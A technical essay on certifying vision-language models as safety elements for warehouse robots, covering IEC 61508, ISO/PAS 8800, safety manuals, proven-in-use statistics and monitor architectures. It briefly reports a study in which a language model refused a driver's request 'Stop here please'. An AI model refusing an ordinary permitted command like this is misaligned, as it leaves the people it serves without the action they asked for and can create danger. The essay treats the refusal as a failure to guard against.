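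IEC 61508, which robot makers are more likely to use, has a similar arrangement called a compliant item. This is an element that the supplier claims conforms to stated clauses of the standard, and it must come with a safety manual. It need not be electronic, and a BSI standard applies the idea to valves and actuators, on the basic condition that the intended use is known.

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that the manual is necessary because the manufacturer knows the element's failure data but normally has no direct knowledge of the rest of the system, the conditions on site, or the facilities for testing and maintenance. The integrator knows those things but not the element's internals. IEC 61508 does not require a certificate, and a product with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply. The Association also advises caution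 when a certificate is based on proven in use. Unlike the supplier of an SEooC, the supplier of a compliant item may base the claim on operating history, although for a VLM that would bring back all the difficulties of Route 2S.

### A specimen for the warehouse robot

Suppose a provider wants to sell a VLM as a person detector for robots like the one in the warehouse. The table contains the core of the detector's safety manual. All the figures are invented, and some come from the example requirement in the previous section. R marks an assumed requirement, which the provider promises to meet, and A marks an assumption of use, which the integrator has to satisfy.

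| | Content | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model answers "yes" if a person is in the robot's path, up to 5 metres away and at least 30% visible, with at most one miss in 36 million demands | The provider, after defining "person" and "visible", but only with a very large test |
| R2 | An answer or a fault signal arrives within 300 milliseconds | The provider, on a named computer |
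| R3 | The model answers "cannot tell" if the picture is darker, more blurred or more obstructed than stated limits | The provider |
| R4 | The model answers "cannot tell" if the scene is too unlike those in the provider's tests | Nobody yet |
| A1 | The named camera is mounted 70 centimetres above the floor, faces forward and has a clean lens | The integrator |
| A2 | The floor receives at least 50 lux, and low sun never shines into the lens | The integrator |
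| A3 | Nobody can enter the robot's path closer than its stopping distance | The integrator |
| A4 | The weights, prompt, picture size and supporting software are the listed versions | The integrator, with the provider's checksums |
| A5 | The robot meets no more than 36 demands an hour | The integrator |

R1 resembles the requirement that was hard to specify when the integrator tried to qualify a finished model, but an SEooC provider has more freedom in defining a person. It can write in the manual that a worker inside a forklift's cab does not count as one, so the integrator knows that the driver needs some other protection. The definition still leaves borderline cases, but the provider has written down where its responsibility ends.

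R4 has no such solution. A provider can measure darkness and blur, but there is no agreed measure of how much two scenes differ in the ways that make a model fail. Lists of known problems help somewhat. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) mentions earlier work that identified 1,470 hazards for computer vision, and the provider could test the model against each one that applies to a warehouse. This would narrow R4 but not make it testable, because R4 covers scenes that nobody thought of.

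The integrator's checks, such as the one for A3, can also be demanding. If someone steps into the path just after the camera has taken a picture, the robot travels 1.5 metres before the next picture and another 0.45 metres while the model produces its answer. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared takes a further 0.75 metres, so the robot needs 2.7 metres to stop, even if the person stands still. In an aisle where people can step out from between the racks two metres ahead of the robot, A3 is false, and even a model that never missed anyone could not prevent a collision.

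The integrator could close this gap by taking ten pictures a second, which would cut the distance to 1.35 metres. But if each picture counts as a demand, the robot would then face ten times as many demands an hour, and A5 would no longer hold. The provider would have to restate R1 in terms of encounters with people, as described earlier. Slowing the robot to 0.5 metres per second instead would cut the distance to about 0.73 metres without affecting A5, but the robot would move a third as many boxes.

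A5 is easy to forget because it concerns the building more than the model. In a warehouse with three times as many people in the aisles, the robot would face 108 demands an hour, and the same model would exceed the SIL 2 limit by a factor of three.

### What providers publish in 2026

AI companies already publish documents with their models. A model card briefly describes a model, its training and its intended uses. A system card is usually longer and reports on the risks and safeguards of a model as people use it in a product. Two of the documents described earlier show that neither is a safety manual.

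| Manual would need | NVIDIA's documentation for Cosmos-Reason2-2B | Google's model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the element | Design and size, with downloadable weights | Named base model, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Safety requirements | No guaranteed rate of detecting people | Gains in monitoring human safety, but no guaranteed rate |
| Limits on conditions | General warning about low light, blur and crowded scenes | Not stated as measurable limits for a robot |
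| Permission for safety use | Left to the integrator to establish | Refused |

NVIDIA could turn its low-light warning into an assumption like A2, but the tests would take a lot of work and the resulting limit would apply to only one camera.

Google's exclusion of safety-critical use is more fundamental. In SEooC terms, it works as an assumption of use that the warehouse robot violates from the first day. An integrator may justify departures from a safety manual, but a justification for ignoring this assumption is hard to imagine, and Google would have supplied no evidence to support one.

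Such exclusions may be partly legal caution, but they also accurately state what Google has and has not verified. Google does not know the robot's speed, the lighting or the height of the camera, and without agreed assumptions it cannot promise anything specific.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (the standard on insufficient performance) to AI. It adds a model of how errors in AI systems arise, a life cycle for AI safety, a method for deriving requirements, and guidance on data, testing and post-release monitoring. A developer who follows it has to address a failure to detect a person, whether the cause was a software bug or a gap in the training images.

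The document does not set a maximum miss rate for detectors. ISO explains that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements. Developers therefore have to build an assurance argument for each project. An SEooC provider has no project yet, so it could write only part of that argument, and each integrator would have to write the rest.

ISO limits the document's scope to AI in series-production road vehicles, and the document does not cover deep neural networks, the kind of network in a VLM, in detail. The scope also excludes the development of models that run outside the vehicle, for example on a cloud server, though their developers may use the document as a reference where no better guidance exists. ISO already lists the document for revision.

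In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a road sign detector. One requirement is that it finds a stop sign in 95% of the frames that contain one within 80 metres. This can be much looser than the warehouse robot's one miss in 36 million because the car sees each sign many times and other software combines the results. However, the requirement does not fully protect the car, because a detector that found 19 signs in every frame and always missed the twentieth would also reach 95%.

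Hawkins also lists the conditions in which the detector has to work: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 across the 43 classes of sign in the data, but the complete set has only about 52,000 pictures. Some combinations cannot occur, and Hawkins merges rare classes and adds artificial rain, fog and glare, but the set clearly does not contain a real photograph of every combination. People in a warehouse vary far more than these signs, which are flat and have standard shapes and colours.

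The example is also encouraging for anyone who wants to start from a VLM. The developers take a network, including its weights, from the perception system of an automated truck and train it further. Hawkins justifies this by the similarity of the two driving tasks. The truck network's history only explains why it is a sensible starting point. The new detector still has to pass its own tests, using data prepared by people who did not develop it. A provider could start from a popular VLM in the same way, but its wide use would only be a reason for choosing it as the starting point.

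Deriving consistent requirements is difficult. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) derive requirements for software that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-free driving is allowed. One requirement demands at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another has the software compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, five scores a second would produce 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 false ones. The limit of one false classification is then 1,800 times as strict as the accuracy requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues present their requirements as a proof of concept. They also include a step that would probably expose the problem, in which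 developers compare measured performance with the permitted risk per kilometre and tighten the requirements if necessary.

They also report that ISO/PAS 8800 requires any modified AI system to be re-approved before it goes back into operation. For the warehouse detector, this has the same effect as A4.

Robot makers may get their own version of this guidance. ISO and IEC are preparing TS 22440, a cross-industry series on functional safety and AI. According to BSI, it covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

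### Dividing the work between provider and integrator

The specimen gives the provider and the integrator separate jobs. With today's general models, the integrator has most of the responsibility but little of the information. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for language models in cars. They separate "upstream" assurance of the general model from "downstream" assurance of the model in a particular vehicle. A carmaker could once require a supplier to document a purpose-built network from data collection to testing, but with a closed general model it has no control over training and sees few technical details.

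Feakins and colleagues tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns a driver's spoken requests into vehicle commands. They spoke 30 requests into a laptop with each of four models. Newer models have since replaced them all. The fastest of the four, GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaged 1.8 seconds from speech to command and took 4.6 seconds at worst. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo responded with a refusal.

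They also compared the models' commands with those of a simple keyword program, and agreement ranged from 57% to 70%. These figures don't measure accuracy, because the keyword program could be wrong. It responded to "Please speed up" by changing lanes, so a model that disagreed with it may have been right. Feakins and colleagues stress that the experiment shows these failures can happen, but included too few requests to show how often.

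The two main failures, delay and refusal, call for different divisions of work between provider and integrator. Integrators can measure delay on their own hardware and choose a faster model if necessary. Refusal comes from how the provider trained the model, and the integrator can only select, test and restrict the model from outside. Feakins and colleagues drafted a safety argument covering both failures and concluded that it was incomplete for each. They ask what providers and safety engineers owe each other but do not answer the question.

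The refusal is easier to handle in the warehouse robot than in the car. Ordinary code can stop the robot after any reply other than a clear "no", including an apology or an empty string. The integrator can verify this code completely without the provider's help. But the code cannot detect a wrong "no", so the integrator still depends on the provider for R1.

The provider's duties would also continue after the sale. If it discovered that the model often misses people in orange vests under sodium lamps, it would have to warn every integrator, and each integrator would have to check whether the fault affects its own site. A company that sells a certified element keeps a list of customers for this purpose, but the developer of an open-weight model usually knows only how many times the model has been downloaded.

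### What existing certificates cover

One company has announced something close to an AI element of this kind. According to *Helm.ai Announces Level 3 Urban Perception System with ISO 26262 Components*, the safety company UL Solutions certified components of Helm.ai's camera-based perception software as SEooCs. The product detects objects in three dimensions and labels every part of a scene, which is much closer to the warehouse task than what an operating system does.

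The certificate is narrower than the headline suggests. It applies to unnamed "components", and the company does not say in its announcement whether these include the trained networks or only the conventional software around them. It covers systems up to "Level 2+", in which a human driver still supervises the car, although Helm.ai also offers the product for Level 3. The rating is ASIL B(D). In ISO 26262, the D in parentheses means that engineers have divided an ASIL D requirement between independent elements, so another element in the car has to meet the rest of the requirement. UL Solutions therefore did not certify that the software can be solely responsible for detecting people.

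Other certificates with "AI" in the announcement concern different things:

- The German assessor TÜV Nord certified aiMotive's aiWare4 to ASIL B, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported. This is the design of a processor that runs neural networks.
- Sonatus (2024) announced an ASIL D certificate for the safety interlock of its Automator AI product.
- SGS's *Geely Auto Awarded First Global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI Safety Certification* (2025) concerns the carmaker's safety process.
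- TÜV Rheinland (2026) certified management processes at the research centre of another Chinese carmaker, Dongfeng.
- Suriyanarayanan (2026), in *World First*, announced the first product certificate under ISO/PAS 8800. The product is a Synopsys chip design for securing network traffic.

An integrator cannot use any of these certificates as evidence that a trained model finds people reliably. They can still be useful, because the case for R2 includes showing that the processor calculates correctly, and a provider with a certified process will probably keep better records.

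The 61508 Association lists what a certificate should contain, including the software version, the certified safety functions, the limits of the scope and a reference to the safety manual. An integrator considering Helm.ai's software should ask for these details. The Association points out that nobody controls how the word "certificate" is used, and that the small print can make an impressive headline claim meaningless.

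### The case for a purpose-built element

The most promising version of this idea is a VLM that a provider develops to detect people near robots. The provider would choose a base model, train it on warehouse pictures, add a "cannot tell" answer and freeze the result. The provider would know what the training data contained and could give an assessor access to the records. Because it would control the design, it could also replace the model's free-form answers with one of three fixed signals.

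The main advantage of a safety element out of context is that builders can share the cost of the evidence. R1 requires 108 million demands without a miss, which is more than most robot builders could collect. If 50 builders need the same detector, one provider can run the test once and divide the cost among them. Microcontroller makers justify their safety work in the same way, and sharing the cost is more realistic than asking each integrator to repeat the test.

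But dim views may be twice as common in a customer's warehouse as in the provider's test, in which case Bishop and Povyakalo's rule can halve the evidence. To serve every customer whose mix of scenes differs by up to a factor of two, a provider would need 216 million clean demands. It could reduce that number by narrowing the assumptions of use, for example to bright aisles and one camera, but each restriction excludes some customers.

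Few companies train a VLM from nothing, so the provider would probably start with weights from a company such as Alibaba or Google. It could document everything it did afterwards and still be unable to say what was in the original training data. Hawkins's example suggests that an assessor might accept this if the finished detector is tested thoroughly enough. But a road-sign detector derived from another driving network is an easier case than a person detector derived from a general-purpose VLM.

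ZVEI explains that an SEooC often contains functions a customer does not need, and that the customer can ensure that the application calls only the intended ones. Fixing a VLM's prompt is a similar precaution, but the unused abilities remain in the weights. The provider could remove much of the language part and train a smaller network that only detects people. This would probably make testing easier, but the product would then be an ordinary vision model derived from a VLM.

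A provider could still have a good reason to keep the full VLM. Its broad training may help it recognise a person in a costume, under a tarpaulin or lying across a pallet, where a smaller detector trained on ordinary workers would fail. To claim this in a safety manual, the provider would have to compare the two models on enough of these unusual scenes, which are the ones it has the fewest pictures of.

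## What operating experience can still support

An operating record that is too weak for a SIL claim can still help an integrator with other safety work. Finding hazards requires the least evidence, because one example shows that a failure can happen. If a blind user reports that a VLM described a closed glass door as an open doorway, the integrator can add glass doors, mirrors and shiny floors to the robot's test scenes without knowing how often the mistake occurs. Chat users may reveal more such failures than a pilot fleet would, because they photograph many things that one warehouse does not contain.

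Sorting failures by type also helps show which problems remain. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, analysed reports of Waymo's self-driving cars in San Francisco handing control to a test driver. Handovers due to software discrepancies became much rarer after about six months. Handovers due to the perception system failing to detect objects accurately did not decline, and in cars that had driven more than 18,000 miles they became more frequent per mile.

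A list of failures from chat would be incomplete, so an integrator can't skip a test just because no user has reported that failure.

### Assessing the runtime separately from the weights

The inference runtime is the program that loads a model's weights and carries out its arithmetic. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents a draft of a technical report, TR 5469, that divides AI technology into layers, with the trained model above the calculation libraries, the machine code and the hardware. The published version, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), has an annex on applying the software part of IEC 61508 to elements of AI technology.

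Past use is better evidence for the runtime than for the weights. The runtime does the same multiplications whether the question is about a fuse box or a person in an aisle, so the change of subject matters much less. Experience with other models can also count if they use the same routines. An engineer can also check the runtime's results, because the product of two matrices has a correct value, whereas "person in the robot's path" has no complete definition.

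The runtime's version, processor and settings still have to match those in the robot. Routines for 4-bit weights are different code from routines for 16-bit weights, so hours spent running one are little evidence about the other. Wide use is also more likely to reveal crashes than slightly wrong numbers, which users rarely notice. The bug that made Anthropic's software occasionally drop the most probable word occurred in a system serving a widely used model. An integrator can look for such errors by running many pictures through both the runtime and a slow reference program and comparing the outputs. But even a runtime without errors will produce a wrong "no" if the model's weights lead to that answer.

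### Turning experience into a prior belief

The rule for clean records ignores anything an assessor knew about the component beforehand. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the operating record. Choosing the prior is difficult because, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, an assessor may be able to justify a statement such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000", but not a probability for every possible rate. The assessor then has to invent the remaining probabilities, which can strongly affect the result if the record contains few or no failures.

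In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can justify, then takes the least favourable result among all the priors that fit those beliefs.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give an example in which an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no dangerous design fault. The system completes a period of operation without a mishap, and the assessor wants to know how likely it is to complete another period five times as long.

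If the system has no fault, it will certainly succeed. If it has one, the assessor doesn't know how often it fails. A very high failure rate would probably have shown up already, and a very low one would do little harm later. The worst case lies between them, at a rate that gives a faulty system about a 69% chance of getting through the first period. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The probability that the system has no fault rises from 0.90 to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.69), or about 0.93.
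2. A faulty system would get through the next five periods with probability 0.69⁵, or about 0.16.
3. The overall probability of success is 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.16, or about 0.94.

No prior that fits the assessor's statement gives a lower answer.

A strong prior can greatly reduce the testing needed. Bishop and colleagues consider an automated car that must be as safe as the average American driver, who is involved in about one death per 100 million miles. The usual calculation requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. If the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than the target, 69 million miles are enough.

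The same reasoning would cut the warehouse robot's 3 million clean hours to about 755,000, but only if the assessor were already 90% sure that the VLM misses no more than one person in 3.6 billion. An assessor who was only 50% sure would still need 2.97 million hours.

Wide use can make it more plausible that a VLM generally recognises people, but it cannot justify 90% confidence in such a low miss rate. Tests on the robot's own pictures are a better source of prior knowledge, which Dong and colleagues intend their assessment method to supply. Bishop and colleagues also warn against excessive confidence in careful development. Early Space Shuttle software, for example, had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

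### Expanding a fleet in steps

Bishop and colleagues use this calculation to decide how quickly a fleet may grow. In a process they call "bootstrapping", a little confidence justifies a little operation, and if nothing goes wrong, that justifies more operation. The table shows how much prior confidence an assessor needs that a system has no dangerous fault in order to be 95% sure that further operation will be free of mishaps.

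| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7.1% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

Suppose the warehouse integrator has 92% prior confidence and runs ten robots for two months without a missed person. These 20 robot-months support another 100, enough to run the same ten robots for ten months or 100 robots for one month. A sceptical assessor with 7.1% prior confidence would allow less than one more robot-month. If the integrator wants to predict 100 times as much operation as has taken place, almost all the confidence has to come from the prior.

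Past operation supports a shorter future period when a fleet is growing, because more robots accumulate operating time faster. At 92% prior confidence, one year without failures supports five more years if the number of robots stays constant, but only about one year and five months more if the fleet grows from nothing at a steady rate.

The method assumes that conditions stay the same, so a second warehouse with darker aisles would need separate treatment. Zhao and colleagues extend it to new environments and new software versions by using what the assessor knows about how the old and new failure rates relate. For a retrained VLM, the assessor would have to justify a belief such as "the new version is probably no worse", which is difficult because retraining can change every answer.

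Even at 95% confidence, as many as one expansion in twenty could lead to a missed person. The result is also a forecast for a limited period, while a SIL caps the failure rate. The scheme is therefore best suited to planning a pilot in which something else protects people.

### A thousand robots with frozen software

Experience from robots of the same kind, doing the same job with the same software, can support a SIL claim. The table applies the formula for clean records to a fleet of 1,000 warehouse robots, at 95% confidence. The last column assumes two eight-hour shifts, five days a week.

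| Target | Clean hours needed | Running day and night | Running 80 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, at the highest permitted rate | 300,000 | 12.5 days | 4 weeks |
| SIL 1, by Annex D | 3 million | 125 days | 38 weeks |
| SIL 2, at the highest permitted rate | 3 million | 125 days | 38 weeks |
| SIL 2, by Annex D | 30 million | 3 years 5 months | 7 years 2 months |

The shortest times are too optimistic. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, IEC 61508 also requires a long history of use, for example a year or more. A year is sensible for a camera anyway, because it includes both winter sun and summer glare. If the fleet misses one person, the time required for SIL 2 at the highest permitted rate rises from 125 days to about 198, provided the integrator does not retrain the model.

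Until the claim succeeds, people need other protection, such as a certified laser scanner, which can also help find the VLM's misses. The robot acts on the scanner's output and only records the VLM's answers. Staff check the picture whenever the scanner detects something in the path and the VLM has answered "no". Many of these pictures will show a box or a forklift rather than a person, but staff will have far fewer to check than if they reviewed every "no". The integrator then doesn't have to rely on users to notice and report misses.

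The scanner is an imperfect reference. Its beam may pass under an arm reaching out from a shelf, and the VLM may miss the person too. The scanner also stops the robot early, so the record will contain few of the close-up views that would follow a real miss. The integrator can add staged tests for both situations.

### Waymo's record in San Francisco

Jäger and colleagues give an example of evidence from the domain of use. By February 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 1,240,569 miles in San Francisco. The study compared them with human ride-hail drivers who had driven about 5.6 million miles in the same city, excluding certain faster roads. These human drivers had one crash with a meaningful risk of injury per 85,027 miles. Because usually only one party is mainly responsible for a crash, Jäger and colleagues doubled this distance to get one crash caused per 170,054 miles.

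They found 21 crashes in the driverless record and judged Waymo's car at fault in five. On their most cautious reading, two of the five carried a meaningful risk of injury. The chi-squared formula gives 97.6% confidence that the cars were at least as reliable as the human drivers. If only one was that serious, the confidence is 99.4%.

This is much better evidence than a chatbot's user count. The cars were doing the job being assessed, on the relevant streets, and California requires companies to report any collision within ten days. But Jäger and colleagues had to decide from the crash reports who was at fault, and the reports were sometimes vague about details such as speed. They also had no data on software versions, which an assessor of a proven-in-use claim would need, so the 1.24 million miles may combine several versions of the driving software.

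The target was also much less strict than a SIL. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, one crash per 170,054 miles is one per 11,000 hours or so, roughly nine times the rate SIL 1 allows. At that speed, the whole record is about 83,000 hours, too few for SIL 1 even without a crash. Waymo's record supports a claim that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers in one city, which may be what a taxi regulator wants to know, but would not be enough for the warehouse robot's safety function.

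### Letting a conventional function stop the robot

An integrator can avoid most of these calculations by giving the VLM no safety function. The VLM plans the work, and a conventional, certified system stops the robot. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) uses this arrangement for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. An AI system predicts how a leak will spread so that operators can act early. A separate emergency shutdown closes the valves when the gas becomes concentrated enough to burn, whatever the AI has predicted. A wrong prediction may still cause an unnecessary intervention.

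In the warehouse, the laser scanner would do the job of the emergency shutdown. This works well for hazards that a simple sensor can detect and that end when the robot stops, but a robot with an arm can cause harm in other ways.

| Hazard | Would the scanner's stop prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The robot drives towards someone standing in an aisle | Yes, if the person is within the scanner's field and outside the stopping distance |
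| The arm swings into someone above the scanner's beam | No, the arm needs its own sensor or force limit |
| A box has trapped someone's hand | No, stopping may keep the hand trapped |
| The robot slowly stacks boxes in front of a fire exit | No |
| The robot puts a heavy box on a stack that collapses an hour later | No |
| The robot leaves a leaking can of solvent beside a heater | No |

The last three actions are harmful even when the robot moves gently, stays well within the speed limit and has no one nearby. The danger comes from what the object is or where the robot puts it.

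Egawa and Mariani describe a pattern in which a supervisor restricts the AI to a safe subset of actions, and it covers some of these cases. Ordinary code could stop the robot from putting anything down near a fire exit on the map, limit the height of stacks, and reject boxes that are not on an approved list. The leaking can is harder because someone or something has to detect the leak. If only the VLM can do that, it has a safety function again, and the integrator needs evidence that it works.

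The VLM can also affect how often the scanner has to act. If it plans routes through crowded aisles, people will enter the scanner's field more often, and the risk assessment has to allow for this. Bishop and colleagues add that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness independently of the vehicle it monitors. Replacing the VLM may therefore require reassessing the safety function, even if the scanner has not changed.

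### How the options compared in 2020

Morikawa and Matsubara included an independent monitor among their five safety concepts for learned components. They scored each concept from 0 to 3 on four kinds of cost or difficulty, where lower is better.

| Concept | Initial work | Extra hardware | Difficulty | Work after retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety monitor | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
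| Three or more redundant learned components | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Assessment of the development process | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Measurement of the dangerous failure rate | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Proven in use | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Proven in use ties for the best total score, despite scoring a 3 for retraining because it does not allow it. Morikawa and Matsubara warn that its conditions can stop a learned component from improving quickly. They considered the monitor the most applicable concept in practice, and they considered assessing the development process and measuring the failure rate the most attractive ways to reduce costs.

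The scores are rough judgements, and some would probably differ for a VLM in 2026. The ban on retraining is now a bigger drawback, because an integrator who freezes a model for years may miss an improvement as large as the one from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Assessing the development process is harder when another company trained the model and publishes only a summary. A score of 1 for the initial work of measuring the failure rate also seems too low when the robot needs 108 million demands without a miss.

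Redundancy may have become easier, since an integrator can download VLMs from several developers. But two VLMs trained on much the same web images would lack some of the diversity that redundant components need. Egawa and Mariani list separate teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors as ways to achieve it.

Guidance has changed the most. In 2020, Morikawa and Matsubara found no technical document with concrete requirements for making learned components comply with functional safety standards. ISO/IEC and IEC have since begun to provide such guidance.

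### Technology classes and the next edition of IEC 61508

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It classifies AI by how a system uses it and how well existing safety standards apply to the technology. The table applies the report's usage levels to the warehouse robot.

| Usage level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | The VLM decides whether to stop for a person |
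| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | The VLM reports that the camera lens looks dirty |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development, with or without automatic decisions in the resulting function | The VLM labels training pictures for a smaller detector |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The VLM's routes change how often the scanner has to act |
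| D | Outside the safety function and adequately separated from it | The VLM writes a daily report on the stock |

Flehmig and colleagues assign their hydrogen system to level D because its emergency shutdown works independently. If the warehouse VLM plans the robot's routes, level C is more plausible, because ISO/IEC gives a change in the demand rate on a safety system as an example of that level.

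The second axis has three technology classes. As Flehmig and colleagues summarise them, engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards, but can do so only partly for Class II and not for Class III.

A VLM that has to detect people is clearly not in Class I, but assessors could reasonably disagree about whether it belongs in Class II or Class III. Existing methods can deal with its response time, interfaces and arithmetic, which favours Class II, but they can't show that it detects people reliably enough. The safety function depends on this ability, so Class III seems more accurate when the VLM works alone. The number of people who use the model does not affect its class.

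The TS 22440 series is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 contains the requirements and also covers AI used to develop safety functions. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as a committee draft.

The third edition of IEC 61508 refers to the same classes, but the 2025 drafts were inconsistent. In BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the scope of Part 1 includes Class I software, and Class II software if it also meets the additional requirements of TS 22440. It excludes Class III software, although a note allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs it. In BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the scope of the software part applies the standard to Class I and then lists Classes II and III without a verb, so a reader can't tell whether they are included. The two drafts also give different clause numbers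 for the definitions of the classes.

This difference could decide whether the warehouse VLM has any route through the standard. If an assessor puts it in Class III, the Part 1 wording excludes its software, but one reading of Part 3 includes it. IEC has not published the final text, and its summary of Part 1 does not list the classes the standard covers. Part 3 has a separate annex with guidance on data-driven systems. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. An integrator planning to use the Class II route should check the final scope clause first, and will also have to wait for TS 22440.
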